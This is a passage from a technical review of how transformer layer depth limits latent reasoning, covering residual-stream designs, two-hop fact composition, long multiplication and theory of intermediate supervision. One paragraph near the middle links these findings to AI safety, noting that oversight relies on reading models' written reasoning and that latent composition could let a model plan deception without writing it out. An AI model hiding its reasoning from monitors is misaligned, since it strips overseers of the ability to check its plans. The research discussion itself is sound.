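This slows the growth of the stream. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In small models, it also made pruning a late layer more harmful, which suggests that those layers were contributing more.

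Later tests cast doubt on that explanation. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with LayerNorm Scaling reached its best performance at an earlier layer and had a lower depth score than an ordinary model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that results with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. LayerNorm Scaling may help training in some settings without making better use of the late layers.

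### New designs for the residual stream

Changing the stream itself has worked better. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters each, with deeper models made narrower to keep their size similar. Two designs clearly benefited from greater depth. The first, hyper-connections, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones that the model learns to mix. The second, full attention residuals, gives each layer its own weighted mixture of all earlier outputs.

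The table compares these designs with Pre-LN. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the final three-quarters of the 32-layer models. They give the share of pairs in which skipping one layer changed the other's output by more than 45%, and the share in which swapping the two layers changed the model's loss by more than 15%.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong skipping effect | Strong swapping effect |
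|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

The hyper-connections model had the lowest loss but not the strongest effects between layers, so stronger dependence between layers does not always mean better predictions. Removing one of its late layers usually did only modest harm, much as with Pre-LN, even though the hyper-connections model clearly gained from extra layers. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that a layer can be useful even if removing it alone does little harm.

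However, going from 16 layers to 70 raised the computation needed to process a prompt by nearly half and more than doubled the memory needed to store earlier tokens. Hyper-connections also became less stable at larger sizes, and their advantage from depth was no longer clear at 1.6 billion parameters. Simplified versions of both designs, related to those in the recent Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, did not improve steadily with depth. Wang and colleagues found a plausible reason in the simplified version of attention residuals, where the first eight layers of the 32-layer model effectively kept reprocessing the original token vectors and made almost no use of each other's results.

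### Growing models and reusing layers

Another remedy keeps the usual design but adds layers during training. Kapl and colleagues started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers, four at a time, which later training could then change. At 1.7 billion parameters, their best version scored 18.6% on maths word problems, compared with 13.8% for a model trained at full depth from the start. The two models predicted ordinary text equally well. On one reasoning task, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Growing the models also made training about 29% faster.

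The benefit of adding layers in stages may depend on where normalisation is placed. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) found that Pre-LN and Post-LN performed almost equally in ordinary training, but Post-LN performed better when layers were added in stages.

Some architectures reuse the same layers several times in one pass, so a step learned early in the network is also available later. This could help with questions that join two facts. Csordás and colleagues tested one such model, MoEUT, on arithmetic. In the four examples they examined, it used more of its depth than a standard transformer. When both models were trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT solved 63% of multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, compared with 48% for the standard transformer. But MoEUT did worse than the standard transformer, with 36% against 41%, when both were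 also trained to predict the questions.

Pruning removes layers from an existing model, while the other remedies generally require training a new one. None of them locates and corrects a particular poor step. Further training of an existing model comes closer, but with mixed results. When Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic, its depth score rose considerably, but the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer.

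Curth and colleagues had more success with GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. After they retrained all the weights, the models used more layers for longer chains, but lost all general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Adjusting only the attention parts with LoRA, a lighter method, preserved language ability and worked on the longer chains, but the answers became readable at about the same layer regardless of chain length.

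## A step that comes too late: questions that join two facts

Removing a layer shows roughly how much it matters, but not whether a particular intermediate result is available in time for the layers that use it. Questions that join two facts are a better test of this. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" has one obvious intermediate result, John Lennon, and researchers can look for it layer by layer. Language models can often recall both facts but still fail to join them when they must answer immediately. Researchers disagree about the cause, and only some of the repairs they have tried have worked.

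### Two lookups in a fixed order

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" takes two lookups. The first finds the performer, John Lennon, who links the two facts. The second finds his spouse, Yoko Ono. If the model writes out "John Lennon" first, the second lookup can use every layer of the network. In latent reasoning, the model writes no intermediate steps, so it has to complete both lookups in a single pass through its layers.

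Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain how the order of the layers could stop a model from joining two facts. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose layer 20 stores the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", and layer 10 stores the fact that he married Yoko Ono. The model gets Lennon's name only after the pass has gone through layer 10, too late to look up his wife there. If the two facts had been stored in the opposite order, the model could have named the performer's wife.

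### Finding Lennon inside the model

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two lookups in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts. They dropped questions a model could answer from only part of the wording, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

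To read a vector, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that copies the vector into a different prompt and lets the model describe it. The prompt listed names, such as Syria and Samsung, with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder "x", which they replaced with the vector. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing Lennon.

Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found the linking entity at the end of the phrase that describes it ("the performer of Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer appeared at the last word of the question, in later layers. In between, attention carried information from the first position to the second, and at least one of three tests detected this transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. They conclude that the models perform two lookups in sequence, and the second can fail because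 the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs.

They tested this idea with back-patching, a form of activation patching that uses the same question twice:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one word in a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the question again, and overwrite the vector at the same word in an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

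The layers between the two points then process the vector again, so the information they store is available again for the second lookup. The table shows the average layer at which the linking entity first became readable, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected at each position.

| Model | Layers | Link readable, right answers | Link readable, wrong answers | Corrected, end of description | Corrected, last word |
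|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These correction rates are upper limits on what the method could achieve. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work for a given question. Biran and colleagues therefore don't offer back-patching as a practical repair, and they expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

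The evidence that the first lookup runs late in failed cases is also mixed. In three of the six models, the linking entity became readable at least one layer later when the answer was wrong. In the other three there was little difference, and in Pythia 6.9B, where back-patching at the end of the description worked most often, the entity became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Back-patching may therefore often help because it gives the second lookup access to facts stored in earlier layers, rather than because it makes up for a slow first lookup. *Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, also places the fault elsewhere. It divides the recall of a single fact into four stages and traces many failures on questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" to the last stage, where the model extracts the answer for the relationship.

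### Two repairs that failed

Even if we drop the questions a model can answer from part of the wording, it may still have read the answers to others somewhere, since many texts about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by making up 693 triplets, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

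They then trained four existing models further, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 triplets, the training also included the joined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without written steps, so that the models had a chance to learn to join two facts. For the other 243, the training covered only the single facts, and the researchers kept the joined questions for the test.

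The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they scored at chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken at random from another question.

The order of the layers alone cannot explain why the models failed so completely. If each fact were stored in a random layer, the first would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues consider this a low estimate, because a model may store some facts in more than one place.

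They nevertheless tried to repair the order directly in Llama 3 8B. They trained the first facts (who is married to whom) into layers 0 to 12 while keeping all other layers fixed, then trained the second facts (who was born where) into layers 12 to 24, and finally trained all the layers on the joined questions. The right answers became slightly more probable, but the model still performed at about chance level.

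The second repair was an auxiliary loss that rewarded the model for working out the linking entity. The researchers chose one layer, the tenth of 32, and the last token of the words that describe the link, such as "Russ's spouse". During training they minimised

total loss = ordinary loss + c × auxiliary loss

where c sets how much the extra goal counts. In one version, the auxiliary loss applied the logit lens to the vector at that point and penalised the model unless "Hay" came out as the likely word. In another, it rewarded similarity to the vector with which "Hay" normally enters the network.

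Neither version helped. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones, so the model had apparently memorised the links it was rewarded for without learning how to find others. The experiment therefore never tested whether a model with the right link in place could use it. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the auxiliary loss rewarded the model only for producing the link, not for using it in a second lookup.

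### Conditions in which models can join facts

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document. But the model may not be joining the facts in this case, because "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text and it can learn to associate them directly. The model also answered some questions correctly without further training when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten other triplets. It then doesn't have to recall either fact from its weights, and attention can reach both at once.

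The most informative success came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. She is fictional, so no text could have contained the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered about 20% of the questions that required both, roughly a third of what its recall of the separate facts would have allowed. This is strong evidence that the model could join two facts it had learned separately.

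This result surprised the researchers. They had explained the earlier failures by saying that a model learns an entity such as Hay in two roles, as the output of one lookup ("Russ is married to Hay") and as the input to another ("Hay was born in Showing"). The vector that makes the model write "Hay" may not be one that a later layer can use to look Hay up. But this does not explain why only one of the two facts needs to be natural.

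Training history may be part of the answer. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Models trained only on single facts recalled about 97% of them but answered about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added sentences that joined two facts for some of the people. In nine versions of the experiment, the models answered up to 76% of two-fact questions about those people, and never more than 2% about anyone else.

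Accuracy also depended on the form of the added sentences. It stayed at 2% when they gave the friend's name as well as the friend's birthday, but rose to 54% or more when they left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did. Accuracy on three-fact questions stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

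### Upper layers that only pass answers on

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts written as symbols. Most of these, the practised facts, also appeared in training examples that joined two facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own.

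The model learned to answer new questions that joined two practised facts. Later in training, it also improved on questions where the first fact was isolated and the second was practised. But it stayed near chance when the second fact was isolated, however long it trained.

The linking entity appeared on time in this model. The logit lens showed it clearly by layer 5, whether or not the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the link's vector at that layer with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training this made the answer wrong, but later the model usually still answered correctly, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The model had learned to represent an entity consistently across facts, so the fault had to be in the layers above.

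Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to how the model learns single facts. When it learns directly that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the lower layers can complete the lookup, and the upper layers only have to turn the answer into an output. In the joined question, the upper layers receive Lennon and have to look up his spouse themselves. They can do this for practised facts, because the joined training examples required it, but training never required it for isolated facts.

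A test supports this account. For single facts, multiplying the vector at layer 5 by one fixed matrix reproduced the final vector almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than change the vector's format. For joined questions, the match was clearly worse, as expected if those layers still had to look up a fact.

The researchers based the first repair on the diagnosis. They trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, but fed them internal vectors for the entity and the relationship instead of words. This training included no joined questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on the joined questions that had previously failed. But the repair adds a stage of training, which requires more computation.

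The second repair was a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice. The output of the first pass becomes the input to the second, so every lookup the layers learn is available in both passes. This is similar to back-patching, except that it happens on every question and the weights are trained with it. The table shows the results, first for invented symbols and then for natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database.

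| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, symbols | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Near-perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping also made the vectors for an entity's two roles more similar. In the ordinary model, the linking entity's vector at layer 5 had a similarity of about zero to the vector that the same entity has at layer 1 when it appears as a word. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This is good evidence for Balesni and colleagues' idea that a mismatch between outputs and inputs stops the second lookup. The gains were smaller in a looped model based on the Llama design, which answered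 54% of the questions about two isolated facts written as symbols.

### Why only some of the repairs worked

The failed repairs probably taught different things from the successful ones. Storing the facts in the right order put Hay's birthplace in Llama's middle layers, after the layers that held the marriages, but the model learned it from questions that gave Hay's name as text. That stage of training didn't teach those layers to start from a "Hay" that the model had worked out internally. The auxiliary loss targeted the first lookup, but in the small transformer that lookup already worked and the second was at fault. Zhang and colleagues either trained the second lookup in the form that a two-fact question requires, or reused the layers so that the two forms matched.

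Their results may also explain the half-invented facts. Nadia's favourite language is an isolated fact, but Llama's training data probably includes many texts that bring up Scala through some other fact and then mention its creator. The question therefore resembles the second row of the table, where even the ordinary model improved. With Russ, Hay and Showing, both facts are isolated, as in the last row.

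The experiments also differ in other ways that could matter just as much. The small transformer was trained on 273,600 joined examples, about seven for every practised fact, while Llama was trained on only 450 joined triplets and already contained a large amount of other knowledge. Balesni and colleagues mention the ratio of joined examples to practised facts as a possible reason for their negative result. Retraining Llama's upper layers on internal vectors for Hay would test more directly whether the repair works in large models.

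Even if it does, engineers generally have to train a looped model from scratch. Retraining the upper layers works on an existing model, but it requires knowing which layer holds the linking entity and having the relevant facts in a suitable form.

### Memorised answers and artificial failures

A model can get a two-fact question right without joining the two facts. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might say the United States simply because she is American. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test set called SOCRATES to rule out such shortcuts. They left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text, and questions that a model could guess.

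On SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 joined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the linking entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. A model may also reach a correct answer by joining the facts and using a shortcut at the same time, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin both through Texas and directly from Dallas.

Tests on invented facts have the opposite problem, because they can make models look worse than they are. From their first experiment alone, Balesni and colleagues could have concluded that language models cannot join separately learned facts at all, but the results with half-invented facts show that models sometimes can. The same caution applies to the small models of Karmim and colleagues, who acknowledge that ordinary text might supply the experience their biographies lacked, since it often mentions related facts close together.

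### Larger and newer models

Small general-purpose models struggle to join facts even when the prompt states them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most on a trillion tokens of text. One test gave the birth years of three people and linked three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, such as Bob. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models almost always found a birth year that the prompt stated directly.

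Larger models have mastered that kind of question. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested recent open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained two facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts as decoys, the models joined the two facts every time. With three facts, they succeeded at least 94% of the time. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions and at most 12% of four-fact ones, even though they knew every fact. The memory figures could be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed shortcuts by checking for direct links in Wikidata, but the models may have read about two entities together elsewhere.

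Some of these tasks stay hard even when the prompt states the facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked them to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40%.

Commercial models have improved rapidly. One type of question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (he was 86, so it is radon). GPT-4 answered about 10% of such two-fact questions without written steps. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of them, and 34% of those with three facts. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-fact questions, but its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so its scores count any reply with visible reasoning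 as wrong, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated them.

The Gemini figures also depended on filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more token positions but no more layers, and a late result still cannot reach an early layer. The improvement therefore suggests that a shortage of layers was not the only problem. Perhaps the extra positions let the model try the same lookup several times in parallel.

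These results matter for AI safety because many plans for overseeing AI agents rely on reading their written reasoning. If models could not join even two facts without writing out their reasoning, they would probably have to write down anything as complicated as a plan to deceive someone. Balesni and colleagues ran their study partly to test this. They warn that trivia questions are an imperfect guide, since an agent may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. *ImplicitHop* makes that warning more serious, because it shows that current models join facts most reliably when the facts are in the prompt.

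Longer chains of facts seem to require more layers and much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, but the training data needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier examples reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

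Looping adds depth without adding weights, and it may already be helping commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly runs its layers repeatedly, can join roughly four or five facts without written steps, even when some are fairly obscure. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three. The two models probably differ in many other ways, so looping may account for only part of the improvement.

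## A step that is never learned: long multiplication and intermediate supervision

Models that fail to join two facts have usually learned both but cannot combine them in a single pass. In long multiplication, a model may never learn to compute the necessary intermediate result. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, traced one failure of this kind to a single missing quantity. When they trained a new model to compute that quantity, the failure almost disappeared.

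### The number behind each digit

Number the decimal places from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers to be multiplied. The digit products that belong to place k are those aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Adding them to the carry from the previous place gives a running total, which Bai and colleagues write as ĉₖ:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁

where the sum runs over all pairs with i + j = k. The answer's digit at place k is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the new carry is what remains when one drops that digit:

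cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

For 12 × 34, the calculation goes as follows, and the answer is 408.

| Place k | Digit products | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit of the answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. Counting places from 0 on the right, the answer's digit at place 3 depends directly on four of these products and, through the carry, on six more. A model that writes the answer from right to left needs only ĉ₂, the total at place 2 including the carry into it, to account for those six. The digit it has just written is not enough, because it is only the last digit of ĉ₂ and leaves out the carry into place 3.

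### Training on answers and training on steps

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers last digit first, the order in which carries arise. A two-layer model trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. Training it for longer did not help, and a 12-layer model did no better.

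The two-layer model also scored only about 1% on the problems it had trained on. Training had failed to fit even these examples, so the model had not simply memorised them and then failed on new problems.

A much larger model may partly avoid the problem. Bai and colleagues mention a two-billion-parameter model that other researchers fine-tuned on multiplication, whose accuracy levelled off at 95%. Chatbots can also avoid the problem by writing out their working or using a calculator. The small models are useful mainly because researchers can examine them closely.

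A second two-layer model received the same problems with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed. Deng, Choi and Shieber had introduced this method in 2024. In the first round of training, an example looked like this:

12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408

Here 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and the number in brackets is their sum. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the written steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps. So two layers were enough for the task, and the first model must have failed because training on answers alone did not lead to a solution that its design allowed.

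### What the failed model lacked

To find what mattered, Bai and colleagues compared the successful model with a failed one of the same design. They first changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the score of each digit in the answer, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In correct multiplication, an input digit at place i can affect the answer at place i and every later place. The successful model showed this pattern, but in the failed one the early input digits did not properly affect the middle digits of the answer.

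They then trained linear probes to read ĉₖ from the second layer, between its attention part and its MLP. For places 2 to 6, the probes made much smaller errors on the successful model. A failed probe alone is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the test on input digits.

The attention patterns suggest how the successful model obtained the running total. Each head in the first layer attended to one pair of digits at a time, which let the model store their product at that token position. Heads in the second layer then collected the stored products, which for the answer's digit at place 2 were a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with those that determine the carry. Two layers were enough because the model used earlier token positions as storage.

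The error on each digit during training shows that the failed model learned places 0, 1 and 7 almost immediately and place 2 somewhat later, but never learned places 3 to 6. By then nearly all the remaining error came from those four digits, so training was adjusting the weights almost entirely to improve them, yet their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. The 12-layer model stalled on the same digits.

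### Teaching the running total

To test this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model without written steps but with an auxiliary loss for ĉₖ. They attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer. While the model produced the answer's digit at place k, each predictor had to output the running total for that place:

auxiliary loss = average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)² over both heads and all eight places

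where zₖ is a predictor's output. The researchers added a weighted version of this to the ordinary loss. The model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with place 5 last.

This is strong evidence that the first model failed because it never learned to compute the running total. But the auxiliary loss did not fully determine how the new model computed that total. The new model collected pairs of digits much as the successful one did, but it also had a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

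The repair depended on people already knowing the right intermediate result. Long multiplication has a textbook method, so a short program can calculate ĉₖ for every training example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their auxiliary loss is specific to this task. Nobody has a formula for the intermediate results in most of what a language model does. Gradual removal also needs correct worked solutions, but training determines where in the network each result is computed. Both methods produced a new model and left the failed one unchanged.

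Supervising a known intermediate result may not be enough, since an auxiliary loss for the linking entity failed on two-fact questions. One likely reason for the difference from multiplication is that a single rule gives ĉₖ for any pair of numbers, but no rule can be used to work out whom Russ married.

### Training effort in stacked networks

Glasmachers warned in 2017 that end-to-end training might break down as systems gained more parts. The main experiment used a tiny module that received one of ten numbers, passed it through four hidden units, and had to output the same number. Glasmachers connected several modules in a row and trained them together. Training effort rose about tenfold with each added module, up to four. With five modules, eight of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations.

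Adding the same modules to a working network also damaged it. The network read handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy by itself. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With four, no run learned anything, and the weights stayed close to their starting values.

In a third experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a game board. One module learned how the board worked, and another chose the moves. Each learned easily when trained separately, but joint training succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the others, the robot learned only to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Glasmachers argues that a module cannot get useful feedback while the modules around it are still untrained.

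These results apply much less to newer architectures. Glasmachers's small modules used sigmoid units, whose output changes by at most a quarter as much as their input, so the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the network. Every signal also had to pass through every module. In a transformer, the residual stream gives the error signal a direct route to the early layers, and engineers routinely train transformers with dozens of layers. The tenfold figure therefore applies to a particular kind of network, and Glasmachers called the examples "necessarily somewhat contrived".

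The 12-layer multiplication model shows that training may not find the right steps even when the error signal has a clear route. Learning them can also take a lot of data. In the larger of two datasets, Yao and colleagues needed 20,000 training questions to teach a GPT-2-style model to join two facts, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. In the smaller dataset, three facts took five times as many questions as two, and four took 20 times as many.

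Most of this need for training data came from the number of possible combinations, not from the length of the chain. When every four-fact question began with the same two relationships, such as "instructor" and "teacher", 20,000 questions were enough. With enough training data, the models also reached 100% accuracy on four-fact questions when trained on answers alone. So intermediate supervision would not have been essential there, though it might have greatly reduced the amount of training data needed.

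### Why smaller steps can be easier to learn

Theorists have tried to establish when and how much intermediate supervision helps. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that a system with meaningful sub-modules can need exponentially fewer examples than one trained end to end. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and their main example is a car that must avoid other vehicles.

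Suppose an accident requires two things: the detector misses a vehicle, and that vehicle is in a dangerous position. If each happens once in 1,000 cases, and the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position, then both happen together at most once in a million cases. Engineers can estimate the two separate rates from several thousand examples each. Confirming a rate of one in a million for the whole system takes on the order of a million examples. In general, if a failure requires T events z₁ to z_T,

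P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where c is 1 if earlier events do not make later ones more likely, and larger if they do. With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The argument is mainly about checking that a system is safe enough, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua infer that training it would be at least as demanding. The argument also depends heavily on c being close to 1. They consider this assumption reasonable because nearby vehicles are easier to detect, but it would not hold if, for example, the same glare hid a vehicle from the camera and caused that vehicle to drift into the car's path.

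*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a more direct result about learning. In its main example, parity, a model receives a string of bits and has to say whether the number of ones in a certain half of the positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Suppose four of eight positions count and the model has identified three of them. Its answers are still no better than chance, because the fourth bit reverses the right answer half the time. Training therefore provides almost no indication that the model is close.

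Intermediate supervision removes this difficulty. The model first learns the parity of two of the relevant bits, then of the other two, and then combines the results. Wies and colleagues proved that even a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, can learn parity efficiently this way. However, the labels supply much of the information needed, since the parity of a pair makes it fairly easy to discover which two positions are relevant.

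Multiplication may be hard to learn for a similar reason. A model that has only three of the four products for place 3 still cannot reliably predict the last digit of their sum, so each product it learns may bring little improvement until it has all four.

Wies and colleagues extended the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They showed that a neural network can learn any such problem efficiently if it gets enough intermediate supervision. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are some such problems that no efficient algorithm can learn even slightly better than chance without that supervision. The positive result was new, since earlier theory had shown only that learning can fail when intermediate supervision is missing.

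The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each intermediate step, so 100 steps with an error rate of 0.01% each give a final error rate of at most 1%. The theorem applies to models that write out their steps before answering. It does not cover the repaired multiplication models, which had to keep the steps inside the network.

### How the number of steps affects the data needed

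Later papers study how many examples a learner needs as the chain of steps gets longer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) imagine an unknown rule that reads a string of bits and adds one more. It then reads the longer string and adds another bit, and so on for T steps. The last bit is the answer. One learner trains on only the starting strings and answers, while another also receives every bit in between. Both are tested on whether they predict the answer.

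The results depend on how varied the possible rules are, as measured by the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no, using a different rule for each combination. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold", the VC dimension is 1. A single number can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives yes to a smaller number, such as 3, and no to a larger one, such as 5.

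Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples a learner needs when it receives only the answers grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T, times the VC dimension, ignoring the dependence on the desired accuracy. For some sets of rules, it does grow that fast. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100 steps, there are cases in which any such learner with fewer than 500 examples will probably get at least a quarter of its answers wrong. With 1,000 steps, the figure is 5,000. If the learner also receives the steps, the number of examples it needs grows at most with the logarithm of T.

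Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that, for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, the number of examples with full steps need not grow with T, even logarithmically. With answers alone, the number can stay constant, grow linearly with T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the rules.

Showing every step helps because each step is a separate example of the same rule. Ten worked solutions of 100 steps each contain 1,000 examples of the rule. A learner given only the answers has to consider many paths from each starting string to its answer, and the number of possible paths doubles with every step.

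Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved such a gap for one simple kind of rule. It multiplies each of the last d bits by a weight and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. When the rule runs for at least d² steps, the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to d² if the examples show only the answers, but to d if they show every step. This describes growth for very large d. Their lower bound on the VC dimension, d²/3024², exceeds d only when d is above nine million, although the real gap may appear much sooner.

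For the same threshold rules, the difference in computing time is larger. Joshi and colleagues showed that linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently find a suitable rule from examples that show every step. Again under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do so from answers alone, even with enough examples to determine the answer in principle. The multiplication experiment is closer to this case, since training could not fit even the examples it had.

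### When the answer is easier than the steps

Intermediate steps can be harder to learn than the final answer. Multiplying two long numbers and then multiplying the result by zero takes many steps, but the answer is always zero. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) gives a formal version of this example, in which the first step can be arbitrarily complicated but every later step outputs zero. A learner needs no examples to predict the answer, but may need any number of them to learn the first step.

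Hanneke and colleagues built an even stranger set of rules, with an infinite VC dimension. After any even number of steps, the answer takes no examples to learn, but after any odd number it can't be learned at all, even from examples that show every step. These cases are artificial, but there is a practical one in speech recognition, where networks trained on transcripts came to outperform systems that had to identify phonemes first.

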